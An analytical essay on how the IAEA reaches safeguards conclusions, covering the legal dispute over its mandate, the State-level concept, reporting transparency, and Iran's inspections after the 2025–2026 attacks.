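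Joyner points to other words in the same paragraph, which say that safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement" and for the exclusive purpose of verifying that material is not diverted to weapons. In *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), he argues that the rules for interpreting treaties require each provision to be read in context, and that the rest of the agreement contains detailed procedures for checking declared material but almost none, apart from the special inspection, for finding anything else. He finds it absurd that the drafters would have given the Agency a large task and the procedures to do only part of it, and concludes that its authority extends only as far as those procedures.

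Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which Joyner himself quotes, also counts against his reading. It lets the Board act when the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion of material "required to be safeguarded under this Agreement". Material that a state hides is still required to be under safeguards, so the provision makes little sense if the Agency may consider only what the state has declared. Joyner's reading is stronger on what inspectors may do to verify compliance. Nothing in paragraph 2 allows them to go wherever they like, and in the last round of the debate Ford denied ever claiming that they had such unlimited authority.

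The drafting history is just as contested. Rockwood reports that the negotiators of 1970–71 rejected a proposal to limit inspection "solely" to the material that the state had reported. Brazil's representative on the Board said in 1995 that she had studied the negotiating records at length and found nothing to support the Secretariat's account of the drafters' intent. The rejection is evidence that the negotiators did not want inspectors to ignore unreported material, but it does not show that they expected inspectors to search for it.

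For twenty years inspectors mostly did not look for undeclared material. Joyner quotes the IAEA's official history and the memoir of Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed its legal office and later the Agency, to show that officials understood their job as auditing declarations. Rockwood agrees that inspectors worked this way but says that this was habit and that the law never confined them to it. The official history also weakens Joyner's case a little, because it records that the drafters accepted no limit on access if the Board decided that a special inspection was urgent and essential. It would be strange to create that power if the Agency had no responsibility for undeclared material.

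Rockwood also cites the Board's decisions on South Africa, North Korea and special inspections, and one on Romania in 1992, all made before the additional protocol existed. Some states object that these decisions concerned particular countries or were only summaries by the chairman. Rockwood answers that all comprehensive safeguards agreements are identical in substance, and that the Board has often made decisions through such summaries, even on non-compliance by Iraq and Romania.

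Joyner's more basic objection is that a safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and one state, so he sees no basis for the Agency's 35-member Board to settle its meaning for both parties. When he made this argument in *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), Tom Coppen of Utrecht University pointed out that states, including Iran, cited the Board's records to interpret the agreement. Joyner thought their lawyers were advising them badly. But he also wrote that an international organisation's authority can come partly from its practice, if states generally accept it. By that test, his case weakens the longer states accept the Agency's practice.

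The Board meeting of March 1995 supports the IAEA's view of its mandate less than the Agency has suggested. The chairman's summary stated that the safeguards system "should be designed to provide for verification" of correctness and completeness, and the Agency has cited it in its reports on Iran as confirmation of that mandate. Joyner first wrote that the Board had never endorsed the summary. After the Agency added a reference to the later part of the record, he acknowledged that the Board had accepted the summary by consensus, as a statement of the broad majority view. But in the same summary the Board left open the legal basis of the proposed measures. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont, 2013) also shows how much opposition there had been. Brazil argued that completeness was a new purpose that needed a new legal instrument, and China, India, Mexico and Russia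 were among the states with similar reservations. The decisions of 1991 to 1993 are better evidence for the Agency's view.

Critics also ask why anyone needed an additional protocol if the Agency already had the authority. Joyner goes further and argues that on Rockwood's reading a protocol would reduce the Agency's powers, because it limits access in ways the comprehensive agreement does not. Rockwood's answer, which seems sufficient, is that authority is of little use without practical means of exercising it. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the Agency must rely on tools such as special inspections, which ElBaradei described as arduous to invoke and almost never used, whereas a protocol makes wider access routine.

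In Iran's case, Ford also argued in the opening round that Security Council resolutions had required Iran to cooperate with the Agency and had given the Agency further standards to apply. Joyner replied that one international organisation cannot enlarge the powers of another by decree.

Some states have taken a middle position, that the Agency may follow up signs of undeclared material but may not search for them. Rockwood calls this disingenuous, since an inspectorate that does not look will rarely find anything. Hans Blix, then Director General, made the point in 1995 with the story of a man who searches for his key under a street lamp because looking there is easier. Blix also conceded that no system can prove that a state has no undeclared activities.

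Both sides agree that a state without a protocol cannot receive the broader conclusion, so their dispute has little effect on which states receive it. The dispute does affect whether a state without a protocol must answer the Agency's questions. If Joyner is right, such a state may refuse to explain a suspicious site it never declared, unless the Agency uses the special inspection procedure. Rockwood feared that this would return safeguards to the methods that had missed Iraq's programme.

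In 2014 some states were still questioning the Agency's authority. In 2015 the General Conference, made up of all IAEA member states, called for safeguards to stay strictly within existing agreements. The Russian and American experts whose papers NTI published agreed that without a protocol the Secretariat need not try to reach the broader conclusion, but that it may assess signs of undeclared activity, ask the state to explain them, and report to the Board if the state does not cooperate. The Agency works in much this way, and the IAEA (2025) still described its task in a state with a comprehensive agreement as covering undeclared material and activities.

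### What a state gains

A state that receives the broader conclusion can expect fewer routine inspections. The Agency calls this arrangement integrated safeguards, and the Board took note of its framework in 2002. Spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until someone extracts the plutonium, so the Agency can check it less often if satisfied that the state has no secret extraction plant. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor where inspections could fall from four a year to one.

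The savings are available to most states with the broader conclusion. The Agency applied integrated safeguards in 67 states in 2019, when 69 had the broader conclusion, and in 71 of 75 in 2024, according to JAEA. Qualifying can take several years. The Agency introduces integrated safeguards only after it completes the work for an initial broader conclusion. Bytchkov and Carlson trace this sequence to Iraq, where the Agency returned to routine inspections only once it could conclude that no undeclared material or activities remained.

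The Secretariat has to renew the broader conclusion every year, but after the first year it does so with fewer inspections of declared material. This is a weakness because, if the Secretariat had missed a secret extraction plant, it would also have relaxed its checks on the spent fuel the plant would need. Bytchkov and Carlson note that the early version of integrated safeguards left open how much verification the Agency needed to draw the conclusion, and how much to keep it. They believe that later planning methods, which start from the ways a particular state could obtain weapons material, have mostly dealt with this.

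The conclusion also improves a state's reputation. The United Arab Emirates had only the declared-material conclusion for 2019. When it received the broader one for 2024, for the third year running, Virgin Radio Dubai reported in *UAE nuclear facilities used for "peaceful purposes," report concludes* that the country had the IAEA's "highest level of assurance". The IAEA also announced that Morocco had received the conclusion for the first time for 2024. This publicity is useful to a state that wants to buy reactors or present itself as a reliable partner, and it costs the Agency nothing. But the praise obscures the fact that a state without the conclusion may just be waiting for its evaluation to finish.

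### The 2015 Iran deal

The broader conclusion ordinarily has no legal effect outside safeguards, but Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave it one. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and some of that relief was due on a date called Transition Day. Transition Day would come eight years after the deal took effect in October 2015, or when the Director General reported that the Agency had reached the broader conclusion for Iran, whichever came first.

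The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. In paragraph 6, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, it asked the Director General to report the broader conclusion to the Board and the Council as soon as the Agency reached it. Under paragraph 7, the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran lapsed when the Council received a different report, so Iran could get much of the deal's benefit long before the Agency had judged whether Iran's declarations were complete.

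The clause gave Iran a fairly weak reason to apply its additional protocol and answer the Agency's questions. An initial evaluation can take several years, so full cooperation might have brought Transition Day forward by only a few years, and Iran would reach it anyway by waiting. Governments on both sides would also have had good reason to press the Agency about its timing, because a technical judgement by the Secretariat, which the Board does not have to approve, would have triggered sanctions relief.

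The Secretariat never had to make that judgement. Iran applied the protocol provisionally, and for 2019 it was among the states still being evaluated. Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, which closed the early route, and the eight-year period ended in October 2023. In November 2025, the United States told the Board that the earlier Security Council resolutions were back in effect (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

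## How the Secretariat reaches a conclusion

For every state with a safeguards agreement in force, the Secretariat has a state evaluation group, a team from its Department of Safeguards that is led by a country officer and whose members know the kinds of nuclear plant the state has. The group plans the year's checks, evaluates the results along with everything else the Agency knows about the state, and recommends a conclusion. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a restricted paper for the Board that later appeared on the website Arms Control Law.

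### Planning the checks

The group begins with an acquisition path analysis, which identifies the technically plausible ways the state could obtain nuclear material for a weapon and breaks each into steps. Each path ends when the material is ready for use in a weapon, so the analysis does not cover the weapon's other parts. The group does not judge whether the state wants a weapon. Valery Bytchkov and Jill Cooley, writing in NTI's collection, report that a path counts as plausible if the state could obtain a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years.

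The IAEA's example is the state described earlier, which could use its declared conversion plant and declared research reactor to make plutonium. For each step, the group sets a technical objective, which is something the Agency should be able to detect. Each technical objective serves one of three general objectives, which are the same for every state with a comprehensive agreement. The last column of the table gives methods that Hibbs, Kuchinov, Rockwood and Tuzov suggest in the NTI collection.

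| Step on the path | Technical objective | General objective | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the declared conversion plant | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material | Established checks at the plant |
| Make the uranium into targets at a secret workshop | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole | Environmental samples at research sites, published research, extra access under an additional protocol |
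| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Established checks at the reactor |
| Extract the plutonium at a secret plant | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole | The same methods as for the secret workshop |

The state has to complete all four steps, so the Agency can discover the scheme by detecting any one of them, and its chances are much better if some steps take place at declared plants. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Agency has a 50% chance of detecting each step at a declared plant and a 10% chance at a secret one. If two steps take place at each kind of plant and the chances are independent, the probability of missing all four is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 20%, so the Agency would detect at least one step about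 80% of the time. If the state could carry out all four steps in secret, the Agency would detect at least one only about 34% of the time.

The IAEA Director General's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised procedure that the Secretariat completed in 2024 for states with the broader conclusion. Groups now sort paths by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. To make these estimates consistent, the Secretariat defined a model secret plant with standard processing times, with help from experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and the United States. Short paths and paths with sensitive steps, such as enrichment, get a higher detection goal. Groups then set a performance target for each technical objective on a path and choose the checks that will meet it. A single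 inspection can serve several objectives.

The group uses this work to write a state-level safeguards approach, which it then turns into an annual plan. If the state lacks the broader conclusion, the plan includes activities for every objective on every plausible path. If the state has it, the group may pursue only selected objectives on selected paths in a given year, according to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013).

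### Six factors that vary by state

Two states with the same type of agreement can receive different checks. The IAEA lets the group consider six "state-specific factors" and describes the list as exhaustive:

1. the type of safeguards agreement in force and the nature of the conclusion the Agency has drawn for the state;
2. the state's nuclear fuel cycle (its chain of plants and activities from uranium mining to waste) and related technical capabilities;
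3. the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material;
4. the Agency's ability to use certain measures in the state, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections;
5. the nature and scope of cooperation between the state and the Agency;
6. the Agency's experience of applying safeguards in the state.

Some of these are easy to establish, such as whether an authority has its own measuring equipment. Cooperation includes whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and how readily the state answers questions. Experience includes the number of unresolved anomalies and practical matters such as frequent power cuts that affect the Agency's equipment.

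Because the first factor includes the Agency's earlier conclusion, that conclusion affects the work done to reach the next one. In 2014 the 53 states under integrated safeguards held 75% of all safeguarded nuclear material but accounted for about half of the Agency's safeguards spending. The 55 states with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol accounted for 2% of the material and more than 20% of the spending. The earlier conclusion probably explains only part of this difference, since the cost also depends on which plants a state has and how many sites inspectors must visit.

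### Collecting and comparing information

Most of the information comes from the state itself and from the Agency's own checks. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 accounting entries a year from all states, and some 2,100 declarations under additional protocols. Staff compare these with each other and with outside records. If two states declare joint research, for example, staff check that the two declarations match. They also check a state's reported stock of depleted uranium against a database of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses depleted uranium as shielding.

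Inspectors collect environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, and laboratories look for particles that do not fit the work the state has declared. In the example state, traces of plutonium at a research institute might come from secret reprocessing, but they might also come from a mislabelled sample or contamination, so staff look for such errors and ask the state about the result.

The Agency buys commercial satellite images, and by 2025 it was also using radar satellites and satellites that photograph the same place frequently. Its analysts read scientific papers, patents, trade data and company websites. Machine learning now helps them find relevant items, which an analyst must validate.

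Other governments, organisations and individuals also send the IAEA information about a state. This "third-party information" includes reports of refused exports and what the IAEA calls information collected "through national means", which covers intelligence. Third-party information is a very small part of the total. The Agency has found some of it accurate and some not credible.

### When an open question blocks a conclusion

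Many questions are easy to resolve. If a report contains an arithmetic error, the state corrects it. If a satellite image shows a building missing from the state's site map, the Agency asks for an explanation and may visit. If the state's information remains inadequate, the Agency can seek a special inspection.

This process depends on how the state responds. On 2 February 2026, Iran told the Agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks on its nuclear sites (IAEA, 2026). Four days later, the Agency asked Iran to let it check the design of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, a check the Agency had cancelled in June 2025.

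An open question blocks a conclusion only if the Secretariat judges that it amounts to a safeguards concern. Its effect depends on what the question is about and how serious the Secretariat thinks it is.

A question about undeclared material can delay the broader conclusion for years without affecting the conclusion on declared material. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General reported that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations. The Secretariat had nevertheless drawn the conclusion on declared material for Iran for 2024.

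If inspectors cannot confirm that declared material is still in place, the narrower conclusion is also in doubt. The Secretariat still drew that conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 despite some unverified material, and the EU noted that the Agency had found no indication of a proliferation concern. The Secretariat withheld the conclusion for material at several Iranian facilities, and the EU blamed this on Iran's "persistent lack of cooperation". The IAEA's account of the process gives no threshold for unverified material, so the Secretariat has to decide case by case.

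### From the group to the Board

The group records its analysis, including any unanswered questions, in a state evaluation report with recommended findings and conclusions. Colleagues in the same division review the report, and the director of the division that carries out inspections in that state must approve it. A departmental committee then examines it, and a section in the office of the head of safeguards checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who makes the final decision and reports on all states to the Board. The Agency also sends each state separate statements about the results of inspections there.

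These layers of review should catch a careless analysis or one official's prejudice. But everyone who reviews a conclusion before it reaches the Director General works in the department that did the inspections. Auditors from outside the department periodically examine its procedures rather than re-examining the evidence on a particular state. The Board could provide an outside check, but it does not ordinarily see the evaluation reports.

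### The dispute over the State-level concept

The IAEA calls this approach the State-level concept because it plans and evaluates safeguards for the state as a whole. Inspectors previously followed the Safeguards Criteria, which the Agency developed in the 1980s. These listed the checks for each type of plant and material, on the assumption that any state might have everything else it needed to make a bomb. Inspectors could complete the list without asking whether every check was useful in a particular state. But governments knew what to expect, and the checks did not depend on anyone's opinion of the government.

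The Secretariat introduced the new term in its annual report for 2004 but gave no detailed description for years. It had first discussed the idea internally as "risk-informed safeguards", which may help explain why some governments suspected that the Secretariat meant to rank them. In 2012 several states complained that they had no clear account of the concept. Russia's questions helped start the debate, according to the organisers of the Russian-American dialogue that NTI published. Some states feared that the concept would lead to biased and politically motivated conclusions, and they worried most about the state-specific factors and the information from other governments.

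The General Conference asked for an explanation in September 2012, and the Director General provided one in August 2013. In that paper the IAEA stated that it did not use the factors "to rate or grade States" and that they excluded political considerations. Board members had further questions, so the Secretariat held six technical meetings and produced a much longer supplementary document in August 2014. In it, the Secretariat committed to using the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement and to consulting each state about its approach. It also denied that the concept was a way to obtain the access that only an additional protocol provides. In its 2015 resolution, the General Conference called for consultation with each state and strict adherence to existing agreements.

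These assurances addressed the legal concern better than the concern about judgement. Bytchkov and Cooley wrote in 2020 that the result of a path analysis still depended on each group's opinion of what a state could build and how quickly. They also reported doubts about whether the Secretariat could assess cooperation objectively. A state could not check for itself, because the Secretariat discussed only relevant parts of the approach with the state and kept the full document internal. No one outside the Secretariat had assessed how well the approaches worked.

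The 2024 procedure addresses some of this criticism by giving every group the same standard times and software. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the improved method for 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other field checks stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. This is some evidence that the concept is not being used to single states out. But all 45 states had the broader conclusion, and the Secretariat was still adapting the method for states without it, where disputes about cooperation and suspicion are more likely.

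Intelligence poses a different problem, because a government may have its own reasons for accusing another. The IAEA says that its staff validate such information before using it and always begin any follow-up by approaching the state concerned. It also says that third-party information has enabled it to pursue questions about whether several states' declarations were complete. Refusing all intelligence would therefore deprive the IAEA of useful leads, as the discovery of Iraq's programme had already suggested.

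The participants in the Russian-American dialogue held that intelligence may help the Agency decide where to look, but that the conclusion has to rest on the Agency's own findings. Four of them, Grigory Berdennikov, John Carlson, Thomas Countryman and Anton Khlopkov, also wanted the Secretariat to describe the information behind its conclusions to the Board and defend it in open discussion. Using intelligence only to plan checks works well when inspectors can visit the suspected site. If the state refuses access, the Agency may be left with an allegation that it can neither confirm nor dismiss, and a government that supplied the intelligence may not want the Board to discuss it.

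### Measuring the search for undeclared activity

At declared plants, the IAEA can express its goals as probabilities of detecting a diversion within a given time. But it wrote in 2014 that it would specify the level of effort against undeclared activity only "in more general terms". Hibbs, Kuchinov, Rockwood and Tuzov wrote in 2020 that it would be useful to learn more about how the Secretariat measures its performance in searching for undeclared activity.

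The broader conclusion relies on finding no sign of undeclared activity, which means little if the search was unlikely to reveal it. Inspectors can calculate how many plutonium containers to check in a store because they know how many it holds. They cannot do the same calculation for hidden workshops because no one has a list of the places where a state might have put one.

The Secretariat has since explained that, under the revised procedure, steps at undeclared sites have performance targets too. The Agency pursues these targets through visits under the additional protocol and analysis at headquarters, and it reassesses at set intervals whether the state could develop enrichment, reactors or reprocessing. This makes the effort more consistent from state to state. But the Director General's 2025 account gives no figures for the targets and no estimate of how likely the work is to reveal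 a secret plant. A group could carry out its whole plan and still have only a small chance of finding one.

Hibbs and his co-authors wanted the Agency to explain its procedures, which it does not regard as especially sensitive, and to publish an account of who decides what. They did not ask it to disclose what it knows about particular states. They also noted that a 2002 IAEA document described all safeguards conclusions as subject to uncertainty, and suggested that the Secretariat repeat this in its annual reports.

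### Inspection results and the annual report

The restricted Safeguards Implementation Report once gave the Board more information about whether inspectors had met their goals. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) compared the report's editions for 2000, 2010 and 2015. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA head of safeguards, was by then at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank.

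For 2000 the Secretariat reported separately on two goals. Inspectors met the quantity goal if they had done enough to conclude that no significant quantity of nuclear material was missing over the accounting period, usually a year. They met the timeliness goal if they had checked often enough to detect a sudden diversion. At the 276 facilities with material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, inspectors fully met the quantity goal in 88% of cases and the timeliness goal in 85%. The Secretariat also analysed each failure, without naming the facility or the country.

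The annual report for 2010 combined the two goals into a single figure and left out the separate results for weapons-usable material. The report for 2015 listed the numbers of facilities, inspections and days of work, but gave no results for the goals. A year earlier, in its supplementary document, the Agency had promised to keep reporting "performance results" in the annual report. The Board could see how much the inspectors had done and what the Secretariat had concluded, but it no longer had the information connecting the two.

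For 2010, the Agency evaluated 31 plants that converted uranium or made fuel in states with the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards, and met its objectives at only 23 of them. The states still had the broader conclusion. Inspectors can miss a goal for reasons unrelated to diversion, such as a broken instrument, so this is not necessarily a contradiction. Heinonen explains that the Secretariat investigates the reasons for a failure and, where appropriate, considers whether it affects the conclusion. But without the results and the reasons, the Board cannot tell whether the Secretariat was right to draw the conclusion.

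Heinonen acknowledged that part of the change followed from the move away from the Safeguards Criteria. A table of goals from the old rules would have described the new approaches poorly. But he pointed out that the Agency's internal guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, so it still had results to report. Confidentiality is a better reason for caution, because a state could use a list of missed objectives to work out where the Agency was least likely to catch it. This is a stronger reason to withhold details about particular plants than to withhold totals.

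Bytchkov and Cooley made a similar complaint in 2020 and asked for information on the Agency's performance and on how well each state met its obligations. Other participants in the dialogue suggested reviving a classified technical report that the Secretariat used to prepare alongside the annual report, or appointing a "safeguards auditor".

The Secretariat has since explained its methods more fully, and it consulted 25 Board members and other interested states about the revised procedure. It now sets performance targets for each state and could tell the Board what share of those targets it met. The report for 2000 is a precedent for doing so without naming a plant or a country.

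## When the Agency cannot draw a conclusion

For 2025, the Secretariat drew no conclusion for 14 states, North Korea, or some of the nuclear material in Iran. It gave no assurance about undeclared material in another 95 states.

None of these gaps is a finding that the state broke its safeguards agreement, though any of them can look like an accusation to outsiders. Only the Board can make that finding. The gaps also have different causes and therefore need different remedies.

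| What the Agency lacks | Why that prevents a conclusion | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement in force | The state sends no reports and the Agency has no right to inspect | Guinea and Somalia until 2026 | The state brings an agreement into force |
| An adequate agreement | The original small quantities protocol suspends the initial report and most inspections | 15 states for 2024, 11 for 2025 | The state amends or gives up the protocol |
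| Access to declared material | Inspectors know what was there but cannot check whether it still is | Iran since June 2025; some material in Ukraine | Inspectors return and verify the material again |
| Assurance about undeclared material | The state has no additional protocol, or the evaluation is incomplete | The 95 states with only the declared-material conclusion | The state brings a protocol into force and the Agency completes its evaluation |

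### No agreement in force

Since the treaty requires a safeguards agreement, a long delay is itself a failure, but it doesn't show what the state has done with nuclear material. Only one party to the treaty still has no agreement in force. Timor-Leste's entered into force in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA, and Guinea's and Somalia's followed in 2026.

North Korea is harder to classify. Its agreement dates from 1992, but an agreement of this type lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty. North Korea is therefore still bound only if its 2003 withdrawal was invalid, and the treaty's members have never settled that question. The answer makes little practical difference while no inspectors are there. IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists "enhanced readiness" to return "if and when requested" among the Agency's tasks.

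The Secretariat draws no conclusion about North Korea, just as it drew none about Guinea, because in both cases it had no verification results to base one on. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons repeatedly since the inspectors left, so its weapons programme is not in doubt. Treating "no conclusion" as the lowest grade for behaviour would therefore be wrong for at least one of these countries.

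### The original small quantities protocol

Fifteen states lost the conclusion on declared material for 2024 because the Secretariat changed its standard. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, justified the change by citing the limitations of the original protocol text.

The Secretariat could truthfully write that it had found no indication of diversion in such a state, but without an initial report or inspections it had almost no way to find one. The 2024 decision was right by the Agency's own requirements for drawing a conclusion. The evidence for these states was much the same in 2023, so the conclusions for that year were too generous.

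The Secretariat was slow to apply its own rule. The Board replaced the original protocol text in 2005, but 18 years later states that still used it were receiving the same conclusion as states where inspectors measured plutonium. After the Secretariat began withholding the conclusion, the number of states affected fell from 15 to 11 in a year. The change may have prompted some governments to act, but states had already been amending their protocols for two decades, so the number might have fallen anyway.

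The new rule applied even to states with an additional protocol, including one of the 15. By the end of 2025, every state with an additional protocol had at least the conclusion on declared material.

### A conclusion that covers only declared material

The 95 states in the last row of the table do have a conclusion, but it does not cover undeclared nuclear material and activities. A third of them have no prospect of getting that broader assurance because they have no additional protocol. The rest are waiting for the Agency to finish its evaluation or, like Ukraine, to renew an assurance they once had.

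A state can also lose the broader conclusion. Libya had it for 2018 but only the declared-material conclusion for 2019. The civil war there is a plausible explanation, because it would have made it hard for inspectors to do the work that the Secretariat needs to renew the broader conclusion each year. But the same change would follow if the Agency had found a suspicious building and was waiting for an answer, so someone who compares only the lists of states for the two years cannot tell whether the cause was a security problem or a safeguards concern.

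### Iran's uranium when the attacks began

Until June 2025 inspectors still visited Iran's declared plants, although Iran no longer applied its additional protocol. On 12 June Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it. They planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The Agency stopped verification as soon as the bombing started, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

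The Agency had a good record of what Iran possessed at that point. In June 2026 the IAEA put the stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg. Most of this was in uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is not far below the roughly 90% usual in weapons. In significant quantities of 25 kg of uranium-235, that is

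440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

Canada, Australia and New Zealand also put it at more than ten in a joint statement, *Agenda item 5(f): Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement* (Australian Embassy in Vienna, 2026). The same calculation for the rest of the hexafluoride gives the following upper limits.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
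|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The last two rows use the larger unit for low-enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich that material much further before using it in a weapon.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg, which contained about a fifth of a significant quantity, was an estimate. Nearly all of the present uncertainty about this material therefore concerns what happened to it after the bombing began.

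### How the 2025 conclusion was lost

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. At the end of July the Agency reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

Some inspections resumed at the end of August, when the Agency returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. In October and November, inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities at Bushehr and in Tehran. They did not visit any of the bombed sites, and Iran did not send the report on those sites that its safeguards agreement requires. On 20 November, the day the Board adopted a new resolution on Iran, Iran declared the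 Cairo agreement terminated.

In a letter of 29 January 2026, the Agency asked for access to two undamaged places that inspectors had not yet seen, and for reports on the bombed facilities. It warned that without these it would be unable to conclude that no declared material in Iran had been diverted. Iran let inspectors into the two undamaged places in mid-February. The Agency said that by then they had visited 12 of Iran's 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the attacks, and that the thirteenth, a power station in early construction, held no nuclear material.

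These visits probably explain why the Secretariat withheld its 2025 conclusion only for the material it could not verify. It had warned in January that it might have no conclusion for the country as a whole.

This was a sensible way to report what inspectors knew. With a single conclusion for the whole country, the Secretariat would have had to either vouch for uranium that inspectors had not seen for months or discard the results of real inspections. But it could vouch only for the less worrying part. The seven bombed facilities that had contained nuclear material included the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, and the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%.

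### Iran during 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the Agency again stopped its inspections. Its analysts used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June but to no other facility. During 2025 the unverified material had been at bombed sites, but the Agency was now also losing track of activities at sites that had not been bombed. It could confirm that, as of late December 2025, nobody was extracting plutonium or uranium from irradiated material at two facilities in Tehran, the research reactor and a medical isotope plant. In June 2026 it could no longer confirm this for either facility.

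Satellite images replaced very little of this. Early in February the Agency had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to inspect them. It could not tell from the images whether the vehicles were clearing rubble, protecting the uranium or removing it.

The Agency knows even less about the new enrichment plant than about a bombed one, which has a known location and a history of inspections, because inspectors have never seen the new plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the Agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed that it was in the Isfahan tunnels. Because Iran declared the plant, it falls under the conclusion on declared sites and material, although the Agency knows about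 as little about it as about a secret one.

The position barely changed in the autumn. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) records that Iran gave no access to any nuclear facility in the months before the September Board meeting. Inspectors then visited Bushehr on 12–15 September, which *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) describes as the only inspection of the quarter. In its November report, the Agency stated that it could not conclude that there had been no diversion of declared material in Iran, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The report used the country-wide wording of the January letter, without the distinction between bombed and undamaged sites that the Secretariat made for 2025.

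The Statement for 2026 may therefore be weaker than the one for 2025. The Agency has to verify the physical inventory at most facilities once a year. In 2026 it inspected several of the undamaged ones only in January or February, if at all. Unless Iran admits inspectors soon, the Secretariat will have little recent evidence about any of Iran's nuclear material outside Bushehr. The Agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by mid-November it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

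### Iran's argument and the Agency's answer

On 10 June 2026, Iran's ambassador in Vienna argued to the Board that access to the bombed sites had been impossible because the threat of attack persisted and no procedures existed for inspecting such places (Najafi, *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, 2026). He added that Iran had cooperated at undamaged sites, that the Cairo procedures had become useless after Western governments brought a new resolution to the Board, and that the Agency had never reported the diversion of even a gram of Iranian nuclear material. In November he told the Board that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would blame the victim rather than the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV.

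Part of this is clearly right. Iran's refusal did not start either gap, because the Agency itself withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and stopped work again in February 2026. The Agency also calls the situation unprecedented, and has reminded the Board of General Conference resolutions that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the United Nations Charter.

Iran also has a reason for secrecy that is separate from the danger to inspectors. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's enriched uranium in his reports, which go to the Board and the Security Council. The United States sits on both, so a complete and honest declaration of the uranium's locations would reach a government that had bombed Iranian nuclear sites and whose president, Iran says, has continued to threaten them. Iran also complained to the Agency about an American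 offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

Grossi answered on 3 February 2026 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of what he called perceived threats. The safeguards agreement requires cooperation without any such condition. In October he told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. The Agency also offered to discuss special arrangements for the bombed sites. For the new enrichment plant, it was willing to begin by examining the design information at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, so nobody would have had to enter a damaged tunnel.

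These offers weaken the claim that inspections were impracticable. So does the Cairo agreement, in which Iran accepted procedures for the bombed sites less than three months after the attacks. The four Western governments that addressed the Board in November 2026 said that Grossi had repeatedly found no current technical reason why inspectors could not return. But security could still be a reason, since a tunnel that is safe to enter in November may be dangerous in December, and the Agency cannot promise Iran that the site will not become a target.

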